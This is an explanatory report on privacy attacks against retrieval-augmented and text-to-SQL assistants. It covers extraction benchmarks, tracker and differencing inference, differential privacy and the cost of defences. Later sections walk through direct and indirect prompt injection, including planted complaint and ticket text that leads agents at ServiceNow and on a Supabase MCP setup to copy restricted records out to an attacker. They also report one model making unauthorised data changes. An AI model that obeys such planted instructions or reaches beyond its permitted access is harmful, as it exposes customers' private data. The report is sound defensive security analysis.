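- The combined score is the number of distinct target passages that the system retrieved and the model reproduced closely enough, divided by the number of all passages retrieved.

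Qi and colleagues also report how often a request got an informative answer based on the target documents.

The retrieval score is easy to misread because it does not divide by the size of the collection. Under the random formula, an attacker who sent the retailer's assistant 50 requests would score 95%, since almost every passage would be new, but she would hold only 9.5% of the collection. After 1,500 requests, she would hold 95% of the collection, but her score would have fallen to 32%. The score measures how efficiently an attacker uses her requests, so it is useful for comparing attacks but is a poor measure of the total loss.

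The table gives the average retrieval scores on the four main collections. The last column is for systems with a similarity threshold, which discards passages that are not similar enough to the question.

| Attack | How it chooses questions | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Builds text unlike the passages already taken | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random embedding | Builds text to match randomly chosen samples of ordinary English | 56.9% | 28.7% |
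| CopyBreak | Alternates new subjects with continuations of stolen text | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions about subjects that worked before | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random tokens | Joins random words and word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random text | Has a language model write random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

DGEA has the highest score without a defence, but it performs well only when the attacker has the same retrieval model as the target. Its score dropped sharply when the models differed, and an outsider would not normally know which one the retailer uses. CopyBreak and IKEA scored about the same either way. The random-embedding attack does not use the answers it receives, yet it scored close to DGEA because its questions were spread over many subjects. When Qi and colleagues also made each attack's questions differ from its earlier ones, every score without a defence rose,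 including random embedding to 71.8% and IKEA to 35.5%.

IKEA's higher score under the threshold may not mean that it extracted more. A threshold reduces the total number of passages retrieved, so the share that are new can rise even if the attacker gets fewer new passages.

At the generation stage, the attacks that asked openly for a copy recovered much more text than IKEA, which mostly got paraphrases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini copied more faithfully than the two smaller models, and Qi and colleagues attribute this to their better instruction-following. In Yao and colleagues' tests, however, RAGThief got nothing from GPT-4o mini on any of four collections, while their own ordinary questions reached between 46.5% and 79.9%. The wording of the copying request may explain part of the disagreement. Of the four styles that Qi and colleagues compared, telling the model to disregard earlier instructions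 worked least often, apparently because it triggered the model's safety training.

### When the documents become a graph

Some RAG systems turn documents into a graph before anyone asks a question. A language model picks out entities, such as people, products and illnesses, and records the relations between them. One of the retailer's complaint letters might become a link between a named customer and a blood-glucose meter. Graphs help answer questions that need facts from several documents, but they also put the facts most useful to an attacker in a compact form.

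*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared data leakage from graph systems and ordinary RAG. The researchers sampled 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 medical conversations, and sent 250 requests in each test. The graph systems leaked less of the original text but more entities and relations. A general request to repeat the context could produce just a summary, so the researchers asked specifically for the retrieved entities and relations.

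This would be a bad trade for the retailer, which needs to protect the link between a person and a medical product but rarely the wording of a complaint letter. An assessor who measured only copied text would wrongly conclude that the graph had made the system safer.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they stored medical conversations and emails in different forms. Attackers got more private information per retrieved token (a word or part of a word) from graph relations than from whole documents. They got the least from fixed-length chunks, which break up a document's narrative and repeat some text where they overlap. Because relations are very short, a higher yield per token does not prove that one request takes more people's data.

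### Defences and what they cost

The similarity threshold is the only one of the benchmark's four defences with a measured loss of usefulness. The natural questions from CopyBreak and IKEA typically had similarity scores of about 0.4 with the passages they retrieved, while the artificial text from DGEA and random embedding scored about 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removed much of what the artificial text retrieved but had less effect on the natural questions. At 0.5 or 0.7, nearly every attack's retrieval score fell close to zero. But as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the system also missed many more of the passages that honest users needed. Attacks that use natural questions are therefore hard to filter out without also losing honest users' questions. Liu and colleagues report the same trade-off for graph systems.

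Summarising tells the model to condense the retrieved passages to what the question requires, without changing retrieval itself. Qi and colleagues' clearest figures come from an additional test on Vietnamese medical questions, where summarising cut the random-token attack's generation score for wording from 100% to 4.2%, and DGEA's from 99% to 12.9%. DGEA's retrieval score stayed at about 40% because the same passages still reached the model.

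Other researchers found summarising less effective. Lyu and colleagues found that it did not substantially reduce the number of passages their attack extracted. In Liu and colleagues' graph tests, it reduced leakage when the attacker would take any information, but could increase it when she wanted something specific. A good summary keeps the information requested, so it may highlight a phone number if the attacker asks for one. Summarising is therefore better at protecting a publisher's text than a customer's details. It may also annoy a customer who needs the exact wording of a returns policy, but the benchmark does not measure that.

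Another defence uses a language model to reject suspicious questions before retrieval. In the benchmark, it blocked most attacks that asked openly for a copy but had no effect on IKEA, because IKEA's questions look like ordinary ones. Instructing the model not to reveal private text from the documents had a similar weakness. The retailer would also need to know how many legitimate questions each defence would reject.

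General-purpose moderation may be even less suitable. Coşğun and colleagues added Llama Guard 3, a model that sorts text into hazard categories such as violent crime, to all five of their assistants to check both prompts and answers. On the Wikipedia collection, it blocked 40.8% of the 2,000 requests, but the attack still recovered 50.7% of the documents, down from 68.5%. On the scientific papers, it blocked only 1.2% of requests, and recovery fell from 96.9% to 96.3%.

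A developer can also rewrite the whole collection in advance, so that the assistant cannot retrieve the original text. This was the strongest generation-stage defence that Qi and colleagues tested on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections. They estimate that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. The cost might be acceptable for a fixed archive, but it would keep growing for a retailer that receives new letters every day. Rewriting also preserves the meaning, so the developer would have to remove the names and illnesses separately.

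*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes defences as limited compared with the rapid growth in attacks. It proposes planting marker text, called canaries, so that the system can detect extraction while the model is still writing its answer.

### Small, public and synthetic collections

A high extraction score from one of these studies does not transfer directly to a real collection, because coverage depends heavily on collection size. The full COVID-19 set has about 171,300 documents, of which Yao and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000. At ten documents per request, 1,000 requests to the full set could return at most 10,000 documents, or 5.8%. Under the random formula, those requests would retrieve almost all of the sample but only 5.7% of the full set, or about 9,700 documents. A breach report would need the number of documents and of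 people affected, so taking a small percentage of a large collection can be more serious than taking nearly all of a small one.

A language model may have seen public documents such as the Harry Potter books or Wikipedia in training, so it could supply some of their wording from memory. A score based on matching text does not distinguish this wording from text copied out of retrieved documents, but coverage figures based on retrieval logs avoid the problem. The retailer's private letters should not have been in any model's training data, so a model would have to copy them from the prompt.

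Lyu and colleagues tested a set of invented financial documents containing labelled personal details. With Llama 2, 99.2% of their targeted requests produced at least one such detail, compared with 62.0% on the medical conversations. The difference may largely reflect how many names and numbers each set contains, since the creators of a synthetic set decide how much personal data to include. To estimate the rate for its own documents, the retailer could add invented customers to a test copy, in roughly the proportion found in its real letters, and count how many it can extract.

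Coşğun and colleagues also ran every assistant on their own machines rather than on commercial services, so no operator was watching for thousands of odd requests. Their attacker could query the whole collection, whereas real organisations often give different users different access rights. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CONTROLNET*, give the example of a hospital assistant that should answer a doctor's questions about patients but not about the hospital's finances. If the retailer enforces such permissions before retrieval, N in the formula becomes the number of passages that the user may read. A customer who may read only the twelve passages about her own orders could then retrieve them all with one question, which would count as 100% coverage without being a breach.

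## PII leakage, sensitive queries and inference from permitted answers

A one-word answer can breach privacy. If a customer asks a retailer's assistant whether her neighbour has bought a blood-glucose meter and it replies "yes", it has revealed that the neighbour probably has diabetes. The reply contains no name, address or number, so a filter that searches answers for personal details would not block it.

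### When one answer leaks

*LeakSealer* contains two tests for a leak, and they disagree about this case. The formal definition counts a leak whenever a personal detail from a retrieved document appears in the answer. It measures the overall risk as

R = E[ Σ Pr(π ∈ a | q, C) ]

where q is a question, C is the retrieved text, a is the answer and π is a personal detail. The sum covers all such details and the average covers all questions, so R is the number of personal details that a typical answer gives away. Under this definition, the "yes" scores zero.

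Under the researchers' rule for labelling their 1,048 interactions, the "yes" is a leak because it adds the purchase to the information about the neighbour already in the question. This rule is closer to the actual harm, but neither test takes into account who is asking. A correct answer about where someone lives gets the same label whether the user is a support agent arranging a delivery or a stalker. To use such labels, the retailer would also have to check what each user is allowed to know.

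The researchers built the test collection from 100 emails, 1,000 invoices and 1,000 prescriptions about invented people, plus a few other documents such as manuals. They put every question to the system twice, once with an instruction not to leak personal data, so that the set would also include answers without it. They trained a detector on 80% of the interactions and tested it on the rest, about 210. The detector caught 95% of the leaks, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Llama Guard 3 caught 31% of the leaks, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, caught 59%.

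The comparison probably makes the trained detector look better than it is. The researchers split the set at random, so one version of a question could be in the training data and the other in the test data. The detector also examines only one question and its answer at a time, so it cannot detect a secret that someone pieces together from two answers.

Testers also have to decide whether to count a model's reasoning as part of its answer. Some assistants display the reasoning before the reply, and it can contain details that the reply leaves out. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models invented personal details and then asked for them back. The models disclosed the details in 52.3% of runs when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models, which included o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now dated.

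Ahrend and colleagues presented the details as the user's own, so repeating them revealed nothing new to the user, and the LeakSealer labellers would not have counted it as a leak. The retailer's prompt, however, contains database rows that the user has not seen. If the assistant shows its reasoning, a customer might read another person's address there even though the final answer omits it.

### Grading personal data by severity

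A leaked job title usually matters less than a leaked card number, so some studies give different kinds of data different weights. Ahrend and colleagues use three tiers:

| Tier | Weight | Kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | Name, sex, job title, company name |
| Medium | 3 | Date of birth, phone number, personal email address, IP address, MAC address (a device's hardware identifier) |
| High | 9 | Credit card number, social security number |

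They use the weights to score tools that detect leaks. Each tool gets an F1 score for each kind of data, and its overall score is the weighted average. The weights for all eleven kinds add up to 37, and the two high-risk kinds, card and social security numbers, contribute 18 of that, or 49%. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, they would contribute 30%.

The choice of weights can change which safeguard scores best. With equal weights, a judge based on Claude Opus scored 0.854 and GLiNER2, a small model that picks out names and numbers, scored 0.544. With the tiered weights, GLiNER2 led by 0.841 to 0.741. The uncertainty ranges of the two tiered scores overlap, so the reversal is tentative. An organisation that buys a detector because of such a score also accepts the view of whoever set the weights about which leaks matter.

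Ahrend and colleagues describe the tiers as a pragmatic abstraction and expect others to adjust them to local policy. They justify the steep weights by saying that severity rises faster than linearly, but they do not measure whether a leaked card number does nine times as much harm as a leaked name. A bank can replace a card number in a few days, while a date of birth stays the same for life. Support agents see phone numbers routinely, but a leaked number can seriously endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

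The list also omits home addresses and health information. If the retailer's assistant disclosed the names of several thousand people who had bought glucose meters, a score based on these tiers would count only the names and rate the incident as mild. The retailer would do better to grade combinations of data as well as single columns, with "name plus medical purchase" near the top.

### Subtracting one answer from another

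An assistant can also reveal a protected fact through answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose the retailer lets managers ask for average salaries but never for an individual's salary. The ten people in one team earn an average of 50,000, so their salaries total 500,000. Without the newest member, the average is 48,000, so the other nine salaries total 432,000. The newest member therefore earns 68,000.

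Neither average is personal data in any ordinary sense, and a detector that checks answers one by one would pass both. The manager could get the same two figures without trying to find out anyone's salary, by asking for the team's average in May and again in June, after one person has left. This kind of inference is called differencing.

Rounding helps a little. If the assistant rounds each average to the nearest thousand, the total for ten people could be off by up to 5,000 and the total for nine by up to 4,500, so the manager can tell only that the salary is between 58,500 and 77,500. That may still be enough to cause conflict at work, and she can narrow the range by asking about other groups that include the same person.

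Other sequences work without arithmetic. The SAFENLIDB paper by Liu and colleagues uses a school database whose rules forbid linking pupils' names to learning disabilities. A user asks for the names of all pupils, then for the names of pupils with no disability. Any pupil missing from the second list has a disability. In another sequence, the user gets each pupil's exam rank and disability status without names, then asks for the name of the pupil who ranked tenth.

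Whether a query is sensitive therefore depends on what the person asking has already learned. A list of all pupils' names is harmless until she has the other list, because the two together reveal the secret.

### Why a minimum group size fails

Refusing to give statistics about small groups does not protect individuals. If the retailer's system required at least ten people in every group, the manager could not get the average for nine. But *The Tracker* (Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz, 1979) showed that someone can get around such a rule by hiding the person of interest inside large groups and then cancelling out everyone else.

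Suppose the retailer's assistant gives total spending on medical products only for groups of at least ten customers. It must also refuse groups that leave out fewer than ten, since otherwise the total for everyone minus the total for everyone but one would reveal that one person's spending. An attacker wants to know how much a certain customer has spent. She chooses a large, unrelated group, such as the 40,000 customers who ordered in 2023, and asks for four totals:

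| Group | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Customers who ordered in 2023 | 1,200,000 |
| Everyone else | 1,500,000 |
| Customers who ordered in 2023, plus the target | 1,200,000 |
| Everyone else, plus the target | 1,500,340 |

The top two totals together include every customer once, while the bottom two include the target twice and every other customer once. Subtracting the sum of the top two from the sum of the bottom two leaves 340, the target's spending. Each group contains tens of thousands of people, so the minimum of ten doesn't block any of the queries.

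The large group is called a tracker. If T is the tracker, C is the target and q is the total for a group, the method is

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

When the smallest permitted group is k people out of n, any group of 2k to n − 2k people works as a tracker. For the retailer, that means any group of 20 to 99,980 customers, which includes almost any category worth recording. The same tracker works against every other customer.

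Raising the minimum does not prevent the calculation until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the table, which here is 25,000 customers. A minimum that high would make the statistics useless for most purposes.

The attacker needs a way to single out the target, such as a customer number or a rare combination of postcode and birth year, and an assistant that lets her define groups freely. Unrestricted text-to-SQL does this by design. A tool that offers only a few prewritten reports, such as monthly sales by region, leaves much less room for trackers, although two of its reports may still differ by one person.

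### Too many answers, too accurately

Another remedy is to make the answers slightly wrong. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim (2003) worked out how wrong they must be. In their model, each of n people has a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have diabetes. An attacker may name any group of people and ask how many of them have a "yes". The system replies with a count that may be off by some amount.

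They proved that if the error is always much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover almost everyone's secret with about n × (log n)² questions about random groups. She then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that runs quickly on an ordinary computer, to find a set of secrets that fits all the answers. Small errors in the individual answers do not protect the secrets, because few sets of secrets fit so many overlapping answers.

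If the attacker can ask about every possible group and has unlimited computing power, even an error equal to a small, fixed fraction of the number of people in the table is not enough to protect the data. This result is mainly of theoretical interest, because a table of 100 people has more than 10^30 possible groups.

For a table of 1,000 people, √n is about 32. Rounding every count to the nearest ten introduces an error of at most five, which looks far too small to protect the table. The theorem describes what happens as tables grow, so it does not set an exact threshold for 1,000 people. But it does show that light rounding can't protect a large database against unlimited questions. With logarithms to base 2, the attack on 1,000 people takes about 100,000 questions, or less than two weeks at ten seconds each.

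Given this result, a system can protect the secrets only by adding more noise or answering fewer questions. A useful system will probably need some of both, and a way to decide how much noise is enough for a given number of questions.

### Differential privacy as a budget

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, provided such a method, now known as differential privacy. It requires that an answer be nearly as likely whatever one person's record contains. Formally, take any two databases D and D′ that differ in a single person's record. A randomised method M of answering questions satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible answers,

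Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

The usual way to meet this condition is to add random noise to the true answer. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's record could change the answer. One person can change a count by at most one, so a count at ε = 0.1 is off by ten on average.

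Under differential privacy, the ε values of separate answers add up, so someone who receives four answers at 0.25 each has used a total of 1. To limit total disclosure, the operator can set a privacy budget, subtract each answer's ε from it and refuse further questions when it runs out. The guarantee holds however the attacker combines the answers, so the operator does not have to anticipate trackers or any other method.

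In the tracker example, suppose the retailer caps each customer's counted spending at 5,000 and answers the four questions with a total budget of 1, or 0.25 for each. The noise in each total then averages 5,000 ÷ 0.25 = 20,000. For an honest analyst, that is an error of less than 2% on totals of 1.2 and 1.5 million. The attacker has to combine all four totals, so their noise accumulates to a typical error of more than 50,000, far larger than the value of 340 she is trying to find.

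The noise needed in each answer grows quickly as people ask more questions. To answer 1,000 such questions on the same budget, the retailer would have to add noise averaging five million to each answer, which is more than the totals themselves. More refined methods of accounting for the budget allow more questions than simple addition does, but they do not remove the limit. The budget also has to cover all users together, at least if they might share answers, and each time the retailer renews it, more could be disclosed about every customer.

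Differential privacy makes averages over small groups the least accurate. If salaries can be as high as 200,000, a team average over ten people at ε = 1 would be off by 20,000 on average, which is too inaccurate to help a manager whose team members earn about 50,000 each. Over 10,000 employees, the same setting gives an average error of 20. Differential privacy cannot help with the retailer's main task, telling a customer where her parcel is, because that answer has to depend on one person's record.

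Liu and colleagues tested adding noise to text-to-SQL results. On one benchmark, when the SQL was correct, the average error was 10.08 at ε = 0.1 and 1.04 at ε = 1, almost exactly the error the formula gives for counts. They scored the method at 0% for correct answers to safe questions because the noisy results did not match the true ones. Requiring an exact match is fair for an order lookup but harsh for a sales report, where 41 may be as useful as 40.

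*PIMENTO* (2026) proposes a way to add less noise. Two correct SQL queries for the same question can have different values of Δ and therefore need different amounts of noise. To count the customers who bought a product, for example, one query might count customers directly while another counts through the orders table, where a frequent buyer has many rows. PIMENTO looks for the correct query that needs the least noise. Its benchmark has 3,673 training and 886 test questions, each paired with several correct queries. The method is also designed to reduce the noise on information that a privacy policy allows the user to receive. That would suit the retailer, whose staff and customers have different rights to the same records.

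### Training a model to recognise sensitive queries

A developer can have the model judge whether the next answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret, instead of adding noise. The first public benchmark for this ability was *SecureSQL* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 932 test cases over 57 databases, each with written rules about what users must not learn. The attacker requests protected data directly, infers it, or combines it with prior knowledge. SecureSQL is now mostly of historical interest as a test of conversations, because its cases average only 1.15 questions and few involve a sequence.

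Liu and colleagues built SAFENLIDB to handle sequences of questions. Before answering, their model checks the current question against the schema, the rules, and the earlier questions with their SQL. It refuses if it judges that the answer, combined with everything already disclosed, would break a rule. Otherwise it writes the SQL. Their benchmark, ShieldSQL, has 540 cases covering nine kinds of attack, with an average of nearly two questions per case.

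The researchers generated the training data automatically, using Llama 3 70B, an open model. For each of 2,000 synthetic databases, the model generated a rule for what to protect. For most kinds of attack, it then wrote sets of SQL queries that together would break the rule, and the researchers discarded any set in which a single result revealed all the protected information. The model also rewrote the queries as ordinary questions. To keep the trained model from refusing everything, the researchers added safe conversations, including attacks in which they had replaced the crucial query with a harmless one. This produced 28,883 examples, to which they added written reasoning about the safety judgement and the SQL.

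Training had two stages. In the first, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small open models, learned to imitate the written reasoning. In the second, each model produced eight attempts at every training example, and software checked whether the safety verdict and the SQL result were correct. The researchers paired good attempts with bad ones and trained the model to prefer the good ones. If a bad attempt had only one faulty part, they replaced its sound part with the matching part of the good attempt. The two attempts then differed only in the faulty part, so the model could not learn a preference based on irrelevant differences in wording.

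The table gives the percentage of ShieldSQL cases that each of three models judged correctly. The trained model is Llama 3 8B after both stages.

| Kind of case | What the user does | Llama 3 8B, untrained | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Asks for the protected data outright | 50.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 |
| Prompt injection | Claims that the rules have changed | 54.6 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
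| Attention redirection | Hides the important questions among harmless ones | 52.8 | 63.9 | 41.7 |
| Extreme-value ordering | Asks separate questions about whoever ranks highest or lowest | 63.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Boundary probing | Compares two ranges that differ by one person | 41.5 | 95.1 | 63.4 |
| Complement query | Compares everyone with those who lack a trait | 52.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Brute-force enumeration | Tries one identifier or value after another | 38.1 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
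| Aggregation inference | Combines totals, counts or averages | 53.3 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Progressive targeting | Finds a harmless marker of a protected person, then asks whose it is | 32.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Safe conversation | Asks nothing that breaks a rule | 57.3 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| All cases | | 52.4 | 84.6 | 79.1 |

The trained Qwen model scored 81.9% overall. The best of the 13 untrained models, DeepSeek-V3, scored 79.4%. When the researchers left out the written reasoning, the trained Llama model's score fell from 84.6% to 68.1%, and when they left out the second stage it fell to 75.6%.

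Liu and colleagues also compared simpler defences. One, which searches the SQL for the names of protected columns, scored 60.2% when given the correct SQL and 47.8% when Llama 3 70B wrote it. Another, called Guard, has a second language model review the correct SQL. It refused between 73% and 90% of safe conversations in ShieldSQL, depending on the model. These figures need some caution, because for two of the models the paper prints identical results for a setup in which the SQL was generated instead of supplied.

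### How far to trust the trained model

The headline score favours SAFENLIDB because the same process produced its training data and ShieldSQL, although four students checked the test cases by hand. Judging from the percentages, each kind of attack has only 25 to 42 cases, so the 80% for aggregation inference is about 24 out of 30.

SecureSQL is a more independent test, and the results on it are much weaker. Training raised Llama 3 8B's overall accuracy from 54.9% to 64.4%, and much of that gain came from refusing less often. The model accepted 79.1% of safe questions, up from 43.6%, and caught 69.5% of inference attacks, up from 56.9%. But its detection of direct attacks, the plainest requests for protected data, fell from 74.1% to 45.0%, so it missed more than half of them. The retailer would still need an ordinary permission check for direct requests.

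False refusals matter because attacks are rare. On ShieldSQL, the trained model refused 15.7% of safe conversations. If ten of every 10,000 conversations with the retailer's assistant were attacks, a model with these error rates would stop eight or nine of them and turn away about 1,570 honest users. GPT-4o would turn away about 930 and miss more of the attacks. The trained Llama model's SQL also returned the right result for only 33.9% of the safe questions in ShieldSQL.

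Some of the "safe" labels are doubtful. Liu and colleagues treat a list of every pupil's disability status as safe if it has no names, because the reader does not know the order of the rows. But databases often return rows in the same order each time, so someone might be able to match the statuses to a separate list of names. A model trained on this label would learn to allow one of the two queries needed for that attack.

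Attention redirection has the weakest result in the table, 63.9%, even though the conversations are very short. The training examples contain at most three questions and their SQL. ShieldSQL does not measure attacks that spread two crucial questions across a 40-question session or across two accounts. Using two accounts is a particular problem because the model cannot consider history it never receives. Any check on sequences depends on the application keeping that history and linking it to the right person.

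### From one person to the whole table

Learning one salary by differencing is PII leakage, but it is not bulk extraction. The same is true of the tracker attack, because the attacker learned only one fact about one person, even though her four questions covered all 100,000 customers. Whether an attack is bulk extraction depends on how many people the attacker learns something about, not on how many rows the database reads.

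Inference becomes bulk extraction when the attacker can repeat it without first learning anything about the next person. An attacker who identifies people by birth year and postcode has to find those details for each one. With customer numbers, she can instead ask for the total spending of customers 1 to 1,000, then 1 to 1,001, then 1 to 1,002, and subtract each total from the next to get one more customer's spending. At one total per answer, covering the retailer's customers would take about 100,000 requests, or 11.6 days, the same as copying the table under a cap of one record.

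Free text-to-SQL could make this much faster. One query can use a standard SQL feature to return 50 running totals, each including one more customer than the last. The work then shrinks to about 2,000 requests and 5.6 hours, the same as if the assistant had returned 50 records at a time. The row cap applies equally to 50 records and 50 totals that reveal the same information. The minimum group size does not help, since nearly all the groups are large.

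This method gives the attacker only one column, which must hold either numbers, such as spending, or yes-or-no facts that she can count, such as whether someone bought a glucose meter. The direct routes described earlier are far more practical for getting names and street addresses. But a list of customer numbers with medical purchases is sensitive by itself, and anyone who can match the numbers to names, perhaps from an old mailing list, can identify the buyers.

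A cumulative quota handles these totals badly. If a total covering 60,000 customers counts as no records, the quota does not stop the attack, but if it counts as 60,000, one ordinary sales report uses up a support agent's daily allowance. A differential-privacy budget avoids this problem because each answer uses up an amount of the budget that depends on how much it could reveal about any one person. It is therefore the better limit for assistants that report statistics, while the quota is more useful for assistants that look up individual customers.

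## Prompt injection as a route to other people's records

A quota or privacy budget limits the person who asks the questions, but in a prompt injection that person may be innocent. In direct injection, the attacker makes the request, and the assistant runs it with the service account's permissions. In indirect injection, an outsider, who may not have an account, plants text that the assistant later reads. When an employee asks a question, the assistant acts on that text using the employee's access.

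### Direct injection

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a mock job site with a chatbot. Its database had a table of job postings and a table of users with their email addresses and phone numbers, and the chatbot's login could read and change everything in it. The researchers built one version with LangChain and another with LlamaIndex, a framework that generates SQL in much the same way. The same attacks worked on both.

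One of their tests resembles the retailer's customer assistant. The researchers added a rule to the prompt that queries should return only the signed-in user's rows, and the software filled in that user's real ID. They then claimed in the chat to be a different user and asked for that user's email address. The attack worked in all 20 attempts with GPT-3.5, whether the chatbot could run one query per question or several. The prompt still contained the correct ID, so the model had two conflicting statements about who was asking, and there was no check outside the model to settle which one applied.

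The same attack worked on all seven models in the study, in every setup where the model was reliable enough to run a chatbot. The models included PaLM 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 needed more elaborate wording than the others. All seven date from 2023, and newer models are harder to attack this way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried similar techniques on more recent models without success, but they did not try to improve the wording, so a more patient attacker might do better.

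Their main experiment used a mock ticket site whose assistant could fetch any web address its model supplied. An administrators' service with user records ran on the same server as the assistant, so the assistant could reach it but outsiders could not. The table shows how often each model fetched and disclosed internal data in ten trials. In the first test, the attacker typed the request, and the assistant's prompt did not restrict addresses. In the second, the attacker planted the request in a concert review, and the prompt listed the permitted addresses.

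| Model | Typed request, no restriction | Planted request, addresses restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

The ten trials took place in a single conversation, so each model could see its earlier answers. A score of 0 or 10 may be closer to one independent result than to ten. A model's resistance to one request is also weak evidence that it will resist another. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records when asked for them directly, but it made an unauthorised change to the site's data in all ten trials of a different test.

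A newer model would make direct injection less likely to succeed against the retailer, but it would not reduce the loss from a successful attack, because that loss depends on what the service account can read.

### Assistants with no rule to break

An attacker doesn't need prompt injection if an assistant already lets users read other people's records. Using LangChain's default prompt, Pedro and colleagues asked in plain English for the contents of the users table and got them in all 20 attempts. They also tested five public applications, but could not test bypassing limits on whose data a user may read because none of the applications had such limits. The results table marks that attack as "not applicable", which an assessor could misread as a sign that the applications are safe.

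Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recount a public report about a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number without checking who owned the order. Order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try. The person who found the flaw obtained other customers' email addresses, then their delivery addresses, and then the shipping details for several orders in one message. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call this prompt injection, but their example is an ordinary request for an order's contact details. Tenable's travel assistant had the same fault and returned other people's bookings to anyone who gave the booking numbers.

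An injection filter is little use when a customer just asks for someone else's order, because there is no injection to detect. A model that resists manipulation well would also answer, since it is meant to look up orders. Before testing elaborate attacks, an assessor should sign in as one test customer and ask for another's order. If the assistant provides it, the retailer needs an ownership check, which would also protect those orders against direct injection.

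### Indirect injection, step by step

Suppose the retailer's staff assistant can read complaints and look up customers. An attacker fills in the public complaint form and includes instructions for the assistant. The database stores them as ordinary text, and nothing happens yet.

Later, a support agent asks for a summary of the morning's complaints, and the assistant retrieves the planted one. The attacker usually can't choose who will ask or when. If the model treats the complaint's text as instructions, it queries the database for other customers' records. The database returns them because support staff are allowed to look up any customer.

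The attacker cannot yet see the data, because the answer appears on the support agent's screen. The attacker needs an exfiltration channel, a path for data to leave the system and reach her, such as an email, a web request or a record she is allowed to read. Direct injection needs no separate channel, because the attacker reads the chat reply herself.

Any of these steps can fail. In the mock job site, planted text falsified the chatbot's answer in every attempt when the chatbot could run only one query per question, but in only 60% of attempts when it could run several. Two security analysts hired by Pedro and colleagues tried planted text on the five public applications. They falsified answers in all nine pairings of application and model, and made the model run extra queries in five of the six pairings where this was possible. The analysts found that triggering extra queries was the hardest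 attack, partly because some applications limited the length of query results.

In the researchers' example of extra queries, the planted text made the assistant run a query that replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's. A second query then answered the innocent user's question, so nothing looked wrong. The attacker could now reset the victim's password and sign in as the victim, even though the assistant had never disclosed a record.

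Adding rules to the prompt had mixed results in the ticket-site experiment. With no restriction on addresses, the planted review succeeded in six of ten trials on Llama 3.3 and five of ten on GPT-oss. When the prompt listed the permitted addresses, it succeeded in all ten trials on Llama and none on GPT-oss. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the restriction made the attack stronger on Llama. But they also changed the planted text for that test, adding a false claim that the list had grown, so the new wording may explain the increase.

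### ServiceNow, Supabase and Salesforce

Researchers have demonstrated the whole sequence on commercial products. ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other office work, and its Now Assist product lets companies run several AI agents that can call on one another. Aaron Costello tested it for the security company AppOmni, and The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings in November.

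Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to work on the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. On a system that could send email, Costello also sent data out that way.

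The agents could do this because, by default, they ran with the permissions of whoever had started the conversation. Agents on the same channel also belonged to one team by default and could find each other. Costello says the attack works only if the tools run without human approval, and he recommends requiring approval for tools that edit records or send email. ServiceNow told him the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that the company did not plan to change the product. AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring such agents. The published example copied only one ticket.

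Supabase provides hosted PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server, a program that lets a model run database requests. In 2025, the AI-security company General Analysis described a developer who connects this server to Cursor, an AI coding tool, and asks to see the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions planted by an attacker. The assistant follows them and copies private data into a text field that the attacker can read. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reports that the assistant's login bypassed all row-level security.

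According to Pomerium, which sells access-control software, the human support agents in this scenario could read and answer tickets but had no access to the sensitive tables. If the assistant had used their role instead of the developer's, the same planted text could not have exposed those tables.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that row-level security remains fully enforced and that there were no reports of customers losing data this way. It also acknowledged that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both can be true because a database can enforce its rules on every ordinary login and still exempt a special one. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to spot dangerous content. It says these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and now advises developers never to connect AI agents directly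 to production data. The retailer can't follow that advice because its support assistant needs real customers' records.

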